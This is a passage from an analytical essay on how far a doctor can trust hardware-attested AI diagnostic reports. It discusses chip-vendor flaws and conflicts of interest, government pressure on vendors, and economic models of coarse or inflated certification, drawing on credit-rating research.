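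By the earlier arithmetic, if the certifier's credibility is 0.7, the chip chain has to hold with a probability of at least 0.82. So the doctor should ignore passes from machines that operators keep on their own premises if more than about 18 percent of the operators with unsound pipelines would spend $1,000 and an afternoon on a forgery.

A vendor may still fix an attack that it calls out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes an attack that requires physical access, places it outside the threat model, and lists fixes for it. AMD began releasing those fixes nine months before it published the bulletin. On Milan processors, the fix did not change the version number of one firmware component, so a verifier that checks only that number cannot tell whether a machine has been repaired. AMD lists a separate status bit that marks repaired machines.

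AMD also excludes some attacks that need no physical access. In these side-channel attacks, a hostile host infers secrets from the way a protected program uses shared hardware. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* advises programmers to write code that reveals less, and AMD's *SNPeek* points to new features in the company's latest processors. A vendor seems to weigh the cost of a repair as well as the wording of its threat model. This is sensible business, but the receiver of an attested report has to guess which weaknesses the vendor will fix.

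### NVIDIA's stakes in AI developers

NVIDIA has a financial interest in some of the companies whose machines it attests. It spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). It has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. It also backs $118 billion of credit, including $105 billion for a data-centre project in Ohio, and has $32 billion of commitments to neoclouds, small firms that buy its chips and rent out the computing capacity.

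The analyst James Kisner told Osmonbekov that NVIDIA is "double exposed" because a slump in AI would cut both its chip sales and the value of its shareholdings. Kisner was talking about demand, but a failed attestation at a large developer could hurt NVIDIA in the same two ways.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a vendor owns 3 percent of a developer worth $1 trillion, and exposing an unsound pipeline would cut the developer's value by a tenth. Keeping quiet saves the vendor $3 billion. If discovery would cost the vendor 1 percent of a year's data-centre sales, which is $4.3 billion at NVIDIA's latest quarterly rate, it gains on average by keeping quiet unless the chance of discovery is above 70 percent. If it would instead lose 10 percent of those sales, a 7 percent chance is enough to deter it. Counting lost profit instead of lost sales would raise both percentages. The deterrent therefore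 depends on whether buyers could go elsewhere, and buyers of the most powerful AI chips have few alternatives.

A vendor with a stake could favour a service without forging anything. It could take a little longer to downgrade a firmware rating, or call an inconvenient attack out of scope, and defend either choice as a matter of judgement. The conflict of interest is mostly potential for now, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documents an attested service that NVIDIA could favour.

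### Operators that make their own chips

Amazon, Apple and Google all design chips and run AI services on them. In Amazon's case, an attestation from its Nitro system has a single chain of signatures, which leads to Amazon's own root, and nobody else can issue one. Nitro does not encrypt memory the way Intel's and AMD's products do, and it offers no protection against an Amazon insider with physical access. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* still rates Nitro as the cleanest model among the big clouds, because a customer only has to verify that one chain and check the measurements.

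This can work well when Amazon hosts another organization's pipeline. A hospital that rents a Nitro machine can't alter the attestation, and Amazon has little reason to help it cheat. But when Amazon, Apple or Google attests the answers of its own model, the company that holds the root key is also the operator, and the party that most wants a pass. The signature may still expose a rogue employee or an intruder, but it offers no more protection than the company's word against a decision by its management. Apple partly addresses this problem by publishing its server software in a public log that outsiders can inspect.

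The physical attacks have made the operator's signature more useful. When a customer checks a protected Intel machine in Google's cloud, the evidence doesn't show that the machine is in Google's building. Someone could run Google's published firmware on a machine in a basement and get an attestation that looks the same. Microsoft's cloud adds its own signature. Intel has designed a general version, in which whoever holds a machine signs a statement saying so, but it had not yet released the tools when the essay appeared.

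All these remedies require trusting whoever keeps the machine, which confidential computing was meant to make unnecessary. They suit a hospital that rents from a cloud company, because the keeper is then a third party. If the hospital keeps the server itself, the additional signature the doctor receives comes from the hospital rather than a third party.

### What governments can ask of a vendor

A government might secretly order a vendor to hand over keys or sign something false. American authorities issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, according to the same essay. These are demands for records that forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The essay argues that such a letter could force a chip vendor to disclose signing keys, but gives no example of this happening.

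*Move fast, make shit* treats attestation partly as a defence against secret orders, because a special version built to spy on one customer would visibly differ from the software the company publishes. Comparing the two versions would not reveal a false certificate signed with the chip vendor's root key.

Governments can also act openly. American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for such chips when companies export them. The draft allows for site inspections, company statements, or a signal that gives a chip's location when it comes online, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's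 Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026).

NVIDIA has publicly opposed government controls inside its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or back doors. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Foster has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. If he is right, NVIDIA let its trade association cast doubt on something its own representatives considered feasible, which is a reason to be careful with any vendor's account of what its hardware can do.

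NVIDIA's position shifted in late 2026. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November amid national security concerns over a personal relationship, and returned 11 days later. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that neoclouds outside the United States must run its Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they will have to use it to prove where their GPUs are, and that a new head of compliance will report to Huang and the board. NVIDIA gave no starting date.

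On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but the act is not yet law. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, puts the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65 percent.

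Location tracking does not let anyone forge an AI report. It might help the doctor, since Chuang and colleagues note that users have responded to TEE.fail by asking for proof that a machine is in a secure data centre. But the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, says such tracking is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Tracking that can tell whether a machine is in Malaysia or China therefore still can't show whether it is in a data centre or a garage across town.

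Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate and would have to prove it has one before connecting. That would give the state power over whether a chip runs, but still not over what it signs. The indirect effect may matter more, because a vendor that depends on export licences and political goodwill would find it hard to refuse a private request from the government.

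### Flaws and deliberate abuse

Vendors also have strong reasons to be honest, most obviously their reputation. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, whose author audited a private AI service called Venice, argues that only a security bug or active collusion can break the chain. The author can't imagine Intel risking its reputation to give signing keys to companies as small as Venice. That argument is persuasive for small companies, but less so for a customer that spends billions of dollars on chips or one in which the vendor owns shares.

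Large buyers can inspect what they buy. *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing* (Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues, 2022), a review done for Google, found leaks of secret data, errors in the cryptographic code and other problems in AMD's security processor. Everyone who relies on AMD's attestations benefits from this work without paying for it, but a buyer looks mainly for faults that threaten its own business.

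Independent researchers also found flaws in 2025 and 2026, but their reports take time to reach receivers. The BreakFAST team told AMD about its attack in September 2025 and agreed to keep it secret until May 2026. For more than seven months, a doctor could have accepted an attestation that AMD knew a cloud host might be able to forge.

There is little sign that any of this has hurt chip vendors commercially. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue rose 110 percent in the year after TEE.fail, though demand for AI would have hidden any loss of confidence.

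These researchers, reporters and vendors describe flaws, but no case in which a vendor deliberately signed a false certificate, gave away a key or planted a weakness. Criminal use of the flaws also looks rare so far. When German researchers published StackWarp, another AMD flaw, in 2026, SecurityWeek described real attacks as unlikely, though it named rogue employees of cloud companies as possible attackers.

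Researchers can find flaws by buying a chip and testing it, but that method cannot uncover a false certificate issued in private. Such a certificate would pass every check, and perhaps only the vendor and the customer who asked for it would know it was false. Current designs do not appear to defend against a manufacturer that keeps copies of keys or builds in a back door. If each deliberate abuse had a 10 percent chance of being discovered, there would be a 73 percent chance that three abuses all stayed hidden.

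## Why do certifiers often report only pass or fail?

A chip vendor has to forge a signature or overlook a flaw to mislead the doctor, but a certifier can leave her poorly informed without breaking any of its published rules. It may test version 3.2 on thousands of scans, learn the error rate for each make of scanner, and then publish only "pass". Economists have found that a monopoly certifier can earn more from such coarse verdicts than from exact ones. They have also found a public-spirited reason for coarse verdicts, which is that they can persuade more companies to apply.

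### How an empty certificate can take the whole surplus

*Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a certifier that learns what sellers know about their goods and then chooses what to tell buyers. It shows that in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

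In a simple case, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Sellers know their goods' quality but buyers don't, so buyers pay what they expect a good to be worth. A good is worth nothing to a seller who keeps it, so without a certifier, every good sells for the average, 1/2.

Now a certifier offers a certificate to anyone who pays a fee of 1/2. If buyers presume that uncertified goods are worthless, a seller who refuses to pay gets nothing. If all sellers pay, certified goods are still worth 1/2 on average and sell for 1/2, which exactly covers the fee. (A fee slightly below 1/2 would make paying strictly better.) The certifier collects the whole value of the market, and buyers learn nothing. Every seller would be better off if nobody bought certificates, but if only one seller stops, buyers presume that seller's goods are worthless.

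A stricter certifier would earn less. Suppose the value of goods is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only goods above a standard *s* pass. Certified goods are then worth (1 + *s*)/2 on average and uncertified ones *s*/2. A seller will pay at most the difference for a pass, and that is 1/2 whatever the standard. Raising the standard therefore loses customers without letting the certifier charge more.

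| What the certifier reports | Sellers who pay | Best flat fee | Revenue per good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass for everyone | 100% | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Pass above 0.5 | 50% | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Pass above 0.75 | 25% | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Exact quality | 50% | 1/4 | 1/8 |

Exact reports earn little because a seller of middling quality won't pay much to have it proved.

The certifier becomes more useful if some goods do harm. Suppose quality is spread evenly from −1 to 1, so the average is zero and buyers won't pay for an untested good. The certifier passes goods at or above zero. These are worth 1/2 on average, so it can charge 1/2. Half the sellers pay, and it earns 1/4 per good on the market. That is again the whole surplus, because it equals the total value of the goods worth selling. With any other standard *s* it would earn (1 − *s*²)/4, which is less.

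*On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) quotes Lizzeri's interpretation of this pattern, that the certifier reveals only as much as efficient trade requires. In the hospital, the operator is the seller and the doctor is the buyer. Such a certifier would tell the doctor that a listed pipeline is better than nothing, but not whether it is slightly better or close to perfect.

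### What the result depends on

Lizzeri's certifier honestly follows the disclosure rule it commits to, so it can report coarse results without lying. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) finds that revealing nothing even has an advantage in this market, since sellers then have no reason to bribe the certifier.

The result also requires that the certifier observes quality and that sellers already know it. Ali, Haghpanah and colleagues point out in *How to Sell Hard Information* (2022) that a seller who doesn't know his own quality, and would have to publish any test result, could decline the test. Buyers would learn nothing from his refusal, and he would keep the whole surplus. If he may hide a bad result, the certifier regains some power, because buyers then suspect that a seller who shows no result is hiding a bad one.

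How much power the certifier regains depends on what buyers expect. In an example from Ali and colleagues, an asset is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the certifier runs a perfect test for free but charges 1 to disclose the result. If buyers treat silence as bad news, the certifier earns 1/2 on average. If they infer nothing from silence, the seller can get 1/2 without disclosing anything, so the certifier earns nothing. A cautious certifier would charge just under 1/2 for disclosure and make the test less precise, so that some worthless assets get respectable scores. This guarantees it about 0.32, compared with about 0.25 with the perfect test.

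Buyers also have to be pessimistic about uncertified goods. If such goods still sold for 0.3 in the market with quality from 0 to 1, nobody would pay more than 0.2 for an empty certificate. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews many reasons why real buyers are less suspicious. They may not know that ratings exist, not understand them, or draw naive conclusions when a rating is missing. Patients, for instance, may keep believing that their own hospital is above average.

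Finally, the certifier has to charge everyone the same fee. Pollrich and Strausz show that it could earn just as much by revealing quality exactly if the fee could rise with the verdict. In the market with quality from 0 to 1, it would charge a seller of quality 0.8 a fee of 0.8, and the average fee would again be 1/2. This creates an awkward choice for regulators, who have blamed fees that rise with the verdict for encouraging inflation. A flat fee removes that temptation but makes coarse verdicts more profitable than exact ones. (Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.)

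### When operators choose their quality

In Lizzeri's market the goods already exist, but an AI developer has to decide how much to spend on better data and testing. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic certification and provision of quality*, let sellers choose how much to spend on quality, which buyers can't observe. If certificates revealed nothing, buyers wouldn't pay for improvements and sellers wouldn't make them. Every good would then be worthless, leaving no surplus for the certifier to take. The certifier therefore has to reveal something, which raises quality, though not to the level sellers would choose if buyers could see it.

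The shortfall comes from the certifier's fee. Suppose sellers' skill *t* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and quality *q* costs a seller *q*²/(2*t*). If buyers could see quality, each seller would choose *q* = *t*, where further improvement costs as much as it is worth, and average quality would be 1/2. McClure's (2015) lecture slides, also called *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, give the condition for the certifier's most profitable policy. Under that policy, sellers with these costs choose only *q* = *t*², and average quality falls to 1/3.

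A certifier can hold quality down even while reporting it exactly, by charging *q* − (2/3)*q*^1.5 to certify a good of quality *q*. A seller with skill 1/2 then stops at quality 1/4 instead of 1/2, because the fee would take half the value of any further improvement. The certifier could earn the same, and hold quality down just as much, by charging a flat fee and revealing quality only some of the time, more often for better goods.

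### When the test tells the operator something new

A hospital may not know how well its model reads images from older scanners until somebody tests it. In *Informative Certification*, Celik and Strausz (2026) distinguish between revealing what sellers already know and running tests that produce new information. They find that a monopoly certifier can profitably reveal everything sellers know but does too little new testing.

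In their example, a good has either high or low quality. Each seller has a private estimate θ of the chance that its good is high quality, and these estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Buyers choose how much to buy, so better information helps them choose a better amount. If buyers believe the chance is θ, the seller can earn θ² from them. If the certifier sells every seller the same uninformative certificate, buyers put the chance at 1/2 and the certifier takes (1/2)² = 1/4.

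The certifier earns more by offering the empty certificate at a range of prices. A seller with confidence θ publicly pays θ², and buyers infer its confidence from the price. The certifier now takes 1/3 on average without testing anything. A perfect test would raise the total gain to 1/2, but sellers who expect to fail would pay almost nothing for it, so the certifier would have to give it away to get everyone to take it. The most profitable menu in this example therefore includes no tests. If information is worth enough to buyers, the certifier sells tests, and the most confident sellers get perfect ones.

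The menu of prices is fragile because each seller is exactly indifferent between the prices, though Celik and Strausz show that a small adjustment would make sellers strictly prefer the honest choice. The menu also works only if buyers can see what the seller paid, and a doctor who receives an attested report sees the pass but not the fee.

More precise tests can also leave the market less informed. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) models sellers who don't initially know their quality, can buy a test, and can hide the result. What they give up by selling is worth more to them when quality is high. The most profitable test for the certifier is precise and expensive, so only some sellers buy it. Those who get a bad result can hide it and pass as untested, which makes the test worth more to buyers of the test.

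A regulator who wanted buyers to know as much as possible would choose a less precise test. If certification isn't too expensive, this test merges the lowest results into one grade and reports the rest exactly. The certifier then earns the most by selling to everyone, and buyers see all the results. As Asseyer and Weksler note, credit ratings have about 20 grades, but only about half of American municipal bonds are sold with a rating. The American government's Energy Star label for efficient appliances has three possible outcomes and covers 96 percent of the country's dishwasher market. Bonds and dishwashers differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

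### Whether the seller or the buyer pays

*Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) finds that certifiers that never lie provide better information when they work for the seller than when they work for the buyer.

Suppose that 30 percent of goods are high quality, worth 10 to a buyer and costing 5 to produce. The rest are worth 2 and cost nothing to produce, and the certifier can test any good for free. If sellers pay for certification, as under issuer-pays, the certifier charges 5. Only the sellers of high-quality goods buy certificates, and all of them do, so buyers learn the quality of every good, including the uncertified ones. The certifier earns an average of 1.5 per good on the market.

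If buyers pay, they use certification as a spot check. High-quality sellers ask a price of 6, and three in seven low-quality sellers ask the same, hoping nobody checks. A buyer who sees this price thinks high and low quality equally likely, and she pays 2 for a test two times in three. The certifier sets its fee to keep her at even odds, because buyers value a test most when they are in doubt. This leaves her as unsure as the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. The certifier earns only 0.8 per good, so it too would prefer sellers to pay.

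This is a good but limited argument for issuer-pays. Stahl and Strausz deliberately leave out bribery, and note that a low-quality seller would like to buy a false certificate no matter who orders the test. Their example also has only two quality levels, so a pass or fail is enough to identify the quality exactly.

### The case for coarse grades

Many certifiers that give coarse verdicts aren't trying to make a profit. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014), in *Coarse Grades*, count 363 environmental labelling schemes, 209 controlled by non-profits and only 42 by for-profit companies. Among 174 voluntary labels from developed countries, they found only five with exact scores or more than a few grades. Their explanation is that applying for a label takes effort, and a mediocre company won't bother if the label will reveal that it is mediocre.

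Suppose again that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that applying costs the seller 0.4. The certifier charges no fee and only wants buyers to be well informed. If it publishes exact scores, only sellers above 0.8 apply. Buyers then value uncertified goods at 0.4, the average of everything below 0.8. A seller of quality 0.7 would gain 0.3 by proving it, which is less than the cost of applying.

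If the certifier instead reports only whether quality is above 0.5, a pass is worth 0.75 and no certificate is worth 0.25. The gain of 0.5 is more than the cost, so every seller above 0.5 applies. Buyers lose the exact scores of the best sellers but learn something about the middle of the market. The certifier does better still with an "honours" scheme, in which sellers between 0.4 and 0.8 get a plain pass and those above 0.8 get an exact score. The table shows buyers' error as the average squared difference between true quality and their estimate.

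| Scheme | Who applies | Buyers' average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No certification | Nobody | 0.083 |
| Exact scores | Above 0.8 | 0.043 |
| Pass above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 0.021 |
| Pass above 0.4, exact score above 0.8 | Above 0.4 | 0.011 |

Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that, in their model, the most informative grading scheme is always either pass/fail or honours, never exact grading. So a coarse verdict alone is not evidence that a certifier is acting in its own interest.

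But their argument supports pass/fail reporting only when applying is expensive. If an application costs 0.1 instead of 0.4, everyone with quality above 0.2 will apply for an exact score. The squared error is then 0.0007, about a thirtieth of what pass/fail would leave. The argument also doesn't apply to compulsory schemes, which don't need to attract applicants. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that all five compulsory labels in their data had fine or exact grades, though they caution that governments may find it easier to require a label where quality is easy to measure.

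It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a certifier is profit-seeking or public-spirited. The pass rate among applicants doesn't help, because in both Lizzeri's model and this one the sellers who would fail never apply. The share of the whole market that holds a certificate is more informative. In the market where quality ranges from 0 to 1, Lizzeri's profit-seeking certifier passes everyone, while the public-spirited one passes 50 or 60 percent. This comparison fails when some goods are harmful, because the profit-seeking certifier then also passes only half the market. A better sign is whether the certifier will publish more detail when doing so wouldn't drive away applicants.

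### What an approved list leaves out

In attestation, a measurement is either on the approved list or not, because hashes either match or don't. But the technology doesn't require the certifier to judge a particular version of an AI system as simply pass or fail. The certifier may have a long report on that version's accuracy, but others can't see those details if it publishes only a hash on a list.

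Lizzeri's assumptions also fit an attested service fairly well. The doctor's computer rejects any measurement that isn't on the list, which has the same effect as pessimism about uncertified services, even if the doctor herself is trusting. If she accepts only one certifier's list, that certifier could charge operators for a place on it and would have little reason to distinguish between them. The assumption that the certifier observes quality perfectly fits least well, because tests of AI models miss things.

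How much a doctor loses by seeing only a pass-or-fail listing depends on how accurate she needs a report to be. Suppose half of the listed pipelines are barely adequate and give correct reports 80 percent of the time, and the other half are excellent and give them 98 percent of the time. A doctor who sees only the listing expects a report to be correct 89 percent of the time. If the benefit of relying on a correct report is 1, the harm from relying on a wrong one is 3 for a doctor who needs a report to be at least 75 percent likely to be right, 5.7 for one who needs 85 percent, and 9 for one who needs 90 percent.

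| Accuracy the doctor needs | Value per report with the listing alone | Value per report if she can tell the pipelines apart | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 85% | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0 (she ignores all reports) | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A single pass mark can't suit all three doctors. The least demanding doctor loses nothing, because she would rely on both kinds of pipeline anyway. The doctor who needs 85 percent relies on every report, including those from pipelines she would reject if she could recognise them. The most demanding doctor discards reports from excellent pipelines.

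The operators of excellent pipelines also lose, because the listing doesn't reward them for being better. If some stop paying for the extra quality and the excellent share falls from a half to a quarter, average accuracy drops to 84.5 percent. The doctor who needs 85 percent then stops relying on listed pipelines, even though they all still meet the certifier's standard.

A few extra fields in each listing would restore most of what she loses.

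| Field | What it should contain | How the doctor can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run | Every test, with its results and the number of cases | Judge accuracy against her own needs |
| Scope | The scanners, patients, settings and tasks covered | Check that the tests apply to her scan |
| Date | When the tests took place and when the approval expires | Discount or reject an old approval |
| Exclusions | What nobody tested, and known failures | Get a second reading where the model is weak |

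The number of cases matters as much as the score. If a model missed none of 30 tumours, its true miss rate could plausibly still be as high as almost 10 percent, compared with about 1 percent if it missed none of 300. Listing every test, including failures, also makes it harder for an operator to show only the favourable ones.

Stating scope can be as valuable as giving a grade. Suppose the figures of 98 and 80 percent describe one pipeline on new and old scanners, and half of the doctor's scans come from each. She needs 90 percent accuracy and knows which scanner took each image, so a line stating which scanners the figures apply to would gain her the same 0.40 per report. The listing also wouldn't have to rank one operator against another. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes AI Assurance Levels, which would add a useful grade for how thorough the audit was but wouldn't replace any of these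 fields.

These details have to reach the doctor in a form that nobody can alter. The certifier can sign a statement containing both the measurement and the fields, so an operator can't attach a good test report to different software. The checking service then has to forward the fields. If it signs only the word "pass", as it might in the passport model, the doctor's computer won't have the details it needs to apply her own threshold.

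More detail has drawbacks too. Dranove and Jin describe how hospital report cards can encourage hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, and how mandatory disclosure of one aspect of quality can lead companies to neglect the others. An operator could likewise tune a model to the published tests. A list of known failures may also help an attacker, although the certifier could give the list only to receivers.

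If certification is voluntary, publishing exact scores might drive away middling operators, as Harbaugh and Rasmusen would predict. To keep them, a certifier could publish scope, date and exclusions for every pipeline, but exact scores only for those above a higher bar. The hospital's regulator could publish every score without losing an applicant, because the hospital can't lawfully use the model without clearance.

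## When does a certifier pass what it should fail?

Lizzeri's certifier tells buyers little, but it never breaks the rule it announced. Other certifiers inflate their verdicts. Economists have studied this mainly in credit rating agencies, companies such as Moody's that grade bonds and other debt by how likely the borrower is to repay. Before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their top grade to many securities backed by American home loans, and these securities then collapsed in value. The sellers had chosen and paid the agencies, just as an AI operator might choose and pay its auditor.

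### What a false pass earns and what it costs

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a rating agency that is free to lie. A company wants to sell a financial product that is good or bad with equal probability. Good products always repay and bad ones default with probability *p*, but nobody knows which kind this one is. The agency announces a fee, and its analysis then gives it a private signal that is right with probability *e*. It shows the seller its proposed rating. The seller pays only if it wants that rating published, and no seller wants to publish a bad one, so the agency earns money only from good ratings.

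A share α of investors are trusting and take ratings at face value. They may manage other people's pensions for pay that hardly depends on the results, or a rule may require them to buy whatever has a high rating. The rest are sophisticated. They know how the agency makes money and can work out whether its ratings are informative.

If a highly rated product defaults, investors learn the agency's private signal. They forgive an honest mistake, but if the agency lied, they ignore its ratings from then on, and it loses future profits worth ρ.

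An investor who believes a product is good buys two units, at a price *V*(good) each. With no rating, every investor buys one unit at a lower price, *V*(unrated). If the agency rates everything good, sophisticated investors learn nothing from the rating and refuse to pay the higher price, so the seller earns 2α*V*(good) from the trusting ones alone. It could have earned *V*(unrated) without any rating, and the difference is the most it will pay for a false one. An agency that lies about a bad signal gets caught if the product really is bad, which has probability *e*, and then defaults, which has probability *p*. The agency therefore inflates when

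2α*V*(good) − *V*(unrated) > *e* × *p* × ρ

Suppose a unit repays 100 unless it defaults, bad products default half the time, and the agency's signal is right 90 percent of the time. A unit with an honest good rating is then worth 95, and an unrated unit is worth 75. These values follow the 2009 draft by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro; the 2010 version also subtracts the return that investors require. If the agency lies about a bad signal, it has a 45 percent chance of being caught.

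| Trusting investors | Value of reputation | Fee for a false rating | Expected loss from lying | Agency's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 77 | 90 | Honest |
| 90% | 200 | 96 | 90 | Inflates |
| 80% | 160 | 77 | 72 | Inflates |

The agency in the second row could still choose to be honest, but it would have to keep its fee at or below 90, because at any higher fee it would gain by lying and sophisticated investors would know that. If it is honest, it earns 90 on half of all products and keeps its reputation, which comes to 245. If it inflates, it earns 96 on every product but loses its reputation 22.5 percent of the time, which comes to 251. A high fee can therefore be a warning sign if the certifier collects it only for passes.

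This market is worse off with an agency that inflates its ratings than with no agency. Trusting investors pay 95 for units worth 75 on average, and sophisticated investors buy nothing. In the hospital's terms, a certifier that does this has a false-pass rate of 1.

### Booms, large clients and better tests

Rating inflation gets worse when more investors trust ratings without checking them, because each such investor makes a false rating more valuable. Sophisticated investors discount a dishonest rating, so only trusting investors will pay for the inflation.

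Booms increase the number of trusting investors. When most investments do well, checking them seems a waste of effort. Defaults are also rarer, so fewer lies are discovered. Late in a boom, the agency also has less reason to stay honest, because it has a lot of business now and expects less later. Bolton and colleagues show this with a two-round version of their model. The agency always inflates in the last round, when it no longer needs its reputation, so its reputation in the first round is worth whatever it expects to earn by inflating in the second. If δ is the weight of the second round's profits relative to the first's, the agency inflates from the start whenever δ is below 1/(*e* × *p*). In the example, the second round's profits would have to matter 2.2 times as much as the first's to keep the agency honest. That is plausible at the start of a boom, but much less so at the end.

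Certifiers are also more tempted to pass large and repeat clients that should fail, since these clients bring more fees. A certifier of advanced AI systems would have few possible clients, and most would be both large and regular.

More accurate tests make false ratings easier to expose, but they also make a good rating more valuable to trusting investors, which raises the price of a false one. Sellers may also respond to better tests by manipulating the information that the rating agency sees. *Credit Ratings* (Cohn, Rajan and Strobl, 2016) finds that when the cost of manipulation is moderate, stricter screening can lead to more of it, because a high rating has become more valuable.

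Sellers of securities made from pooled loans could also discuss a disappointing rating with the agency, rearrange the product and try again. When Bolton and colleagues extend their model to cover this, a seller with a bad rating improves part of the product just enough to earn a good rating. They find that the rearrangement reduces efficiency, because its only purpose is to win over trusting investors. An AI developer that learns which scans its model misread could likewise train the model on those scans and return for a second test. The model might improve, but its score would overstate the improvement.

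### When reputation stops working

After the subprime crisis, rating agencies argued that concern for their reputation kept them from being lax. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models this defence and finds that it holds only if a large enough share of an agency's income comes from something other than rating complex products. If complex products are a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency is too lax, and it is certain to inflate ratings once its reputation is good enough.

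The last part of that result seems backwards, since an agency with a good reputation has more to lose. In such models, which Jeon and Lovo (2013) survey in *Credit Rating Industry*, investors don't know whether the agency is committed to the truth or is an opportunist that does whatever pays best. Its reputation is the probability they assign to its being committed to the truth, and the fee it can charge for a good rating rises with that probability. It earns no fee for a bad rating, because the project doesn't go ahead.

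An opportunistic rating agency that few people trust can't charge much for a rating, so it has a reason to be honest while it builds a record. Once investors are almost sure that it is committed to the truth, more honesty can hardly raise its fee, and a false rating sells for more than before. The agency then starts to trade its reputation for fees. Bolton and colleagues describe the outcome as a cycle of accurate ratings followed by inflated ones. This is a problem for the doctor, who would naturally look for a certifier with a long clean record.

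A rough calculation shows how income from other work can keep a certifier honest. Suppose a certifier tests ten AI pipelines a year, half of them unsound, and earns a fee of 1 for each pass. It earns 5 a year if it is honest and 10 if it passes everything. Suppose passing everything also carries a 20 percent chance of a scandal that costs it three years of honest income. With no other work, its expected loss is 3, less than the 5 it gains by passing everything. If it also earns 4 a year from testing X-ray machines, and the scandal would cost it three years of that income too, its expected loss rises to 5.4 and it does better by being honest. With these numbers, at least 40 percent of its total honest income must come from other work. But if X-ray customers wouldn't care about an AI scandal, that income gives the certifier no added reason to be honest.

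Mathis and colleagues offer some evidence for their model. Over the eight years they studied, the three main agencies gave their top grade to a growing share of securities backed by risky American home loans. The agencies may have become more lax, but a change in the securities could also explain the rise.

A certifier's clients can also reward a reputation for leniency. Jeon and Lovo describe a model by Frenkel in which sellers know the quality of their own products, so they notice generous ratings that investors can't detect. An agency can then become known among its clients as lenient while keeping its good name with the public. If a few AI developers hired the same auditors every year, they would be well placed to notice lenient audits.

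Reputation matters even less if the law creates the demand for certificates. American financial rules long required or rewarded holding highly rated debt. Jeon and Lovo discuss the view that rating agencies were therefore selling permission to invest, which was worth buying whether or not the ratings were accurate. Jeon and Lovo also note that the main agencies remained very powerful after the crisis despite losing their reputation. If a government required hospitals to use only listed AI pipelines, an auditor on its approved register would be in a similar position.

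Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, are more optimistic than Mathis and colleagues about how well reputation restrains the agency. In their model, reputation keeps ratings sound, and the remaining distortion arises because sellers can hide ratings they have bought, which nobody in this debate expects reputation to prevent.

### Shopping among honest certifiers

A receiver can be misled even when no certifier inflates its ratings. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) assumes that every agency reports exactly what it finds. The seller can get a private rating from each of two agencies and then choose which, if any, to pay to publish. Each rating is right on average but contains a random error, which is larger for more complex products.

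A seller that has bought two ratings can publish both, which makes investors more certain and so willing to pay more, or publish only the higher one, which makes the product look better. The further apart the ratings are, the more the seller can gain by hiding the lower one. Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain why rating inflation became a concern only when complex securities spread, although sellers had paid for ratings since the 1970s. Sales of one such type of security grew from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006. The bias stops growing once ratings become too noisy to influence investors, because sellers then stop buying them. Before that point, a seller may prefer to make its product more complex, since a wider spread of ratings raises the highest one.

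If certifiers' errors are independent and normally distributed, the higher of two ratings overstates quality by 0.56 standard deviations on average, and the highest of three by 0.85. Suppose a diagnostic model is right 82 percent of the time, and certifiers' estimates of its accuracy have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The higher of two estimates will average 84.8 percent and the highest of three 86.2 percent, so a doctor who needs 85 percent accuracy might well rely on a model she should reject. If the standard deviation were only 1 point, the highest of three would average 82.8 percent.

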